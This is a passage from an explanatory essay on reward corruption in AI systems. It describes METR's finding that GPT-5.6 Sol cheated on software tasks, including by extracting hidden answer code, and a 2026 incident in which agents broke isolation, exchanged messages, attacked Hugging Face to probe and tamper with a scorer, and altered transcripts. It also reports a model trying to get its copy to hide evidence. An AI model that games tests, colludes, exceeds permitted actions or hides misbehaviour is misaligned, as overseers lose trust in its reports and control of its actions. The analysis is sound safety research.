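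It is less clear how much AI systems gain by adapting their arguments to a particular person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects in 2025. The therapy chatbots' success in finding susceptible users doesn't settle the question. Those users already wanted encouragement, and recognising them is probably easier than changing the mind of someone who disagrees.

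### Cheating in a test of ability

Models can also interfere with the signal instead of the person. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a carefully designed series of tasks with exploitable rewards, to see whether models that had learned to flatter people would go on to tamper with their own rewards. According to Williams and colleagues, tampering occurred only in very rare cases. Wen and colleagues add that an experiment designed to produce bad behaviour may not tell us what ordinary training does.

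By 2026, cheating was common enough to spoil a measurement of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the model on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

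| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. If the model cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, counting the attempt as a failure underestimates its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it hasn't done. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

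Here the corrupt observations mislead the people who study the agent, rather than the agent itself as in a CRMDP. METR could identify many of the corrupt scores because the cheating was fairly obvious. If the model also cheated in ways that METR missed, even the standard method counts those attempts as successes, and the estimate of 11.3 hours may be too high.

METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the model may not have been solely responsible. But other models cheated less in the same set-up, which suggests that the prompts don't fully explain the cheating. The results don't show whether the model planned to deceive its evaluators or had simply learned that such shortcuts earn a high score.

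METR found it reassuring that this behaviour was easy to see, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. To reduce the pressure on the model to hide its intentions, OpenAI does not train it on whether its written reasoning looks acceptable. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the post, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

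### Agents that wanted to understand their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

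The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many of them had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way, which the test's designers estimate is unintentionally true of about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive or alter it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the answers would have passed.

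Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents most often said they joined the attack to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

The agents wrote about the scorer, formed hypotheses about it, divided up the work and gathered evidence over several days, which is much closer to planning than anything in the earlier experiments. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect an advanced agent to treat the source of its reward this way. But these agents were not confused about whether the task or the score was the real goal. They understood that their instructions ruled out what they were doing and pursued the score anyway.

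This is also a problem for Kosoy's view that most intentional catastrophes result from ignorance. The agents were ignorant about the scorer, but METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, so knowing more about what people wanted would probably not have stopped them.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information that could only help other agents, which is not how a simple reward maximiser would behave. METR attributes this partly to the agents' general tendency to help their peers. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had taught them to work together in certain situations, which might explain why they accepted requests from each other. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so we don't know whether training had rewarded earlier attempts to defeat a scorer.

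The impossible tasks are another part of the explanation. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee for quantilisation assumes that many sound states have a high reward, so an agent can do well without entering a corrupt one. But an agent given an impossible task can pass only by cheating. Designers could reduce this incentive to cheat by checking that every task has a solution, or by rewarding agents that correctly report that a task has none.

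The systems METR was investigating influenced some of the evidence it relied on. The agents had altered some of the recorded results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although all the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. These copies missed data, made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR did not catch them lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed.
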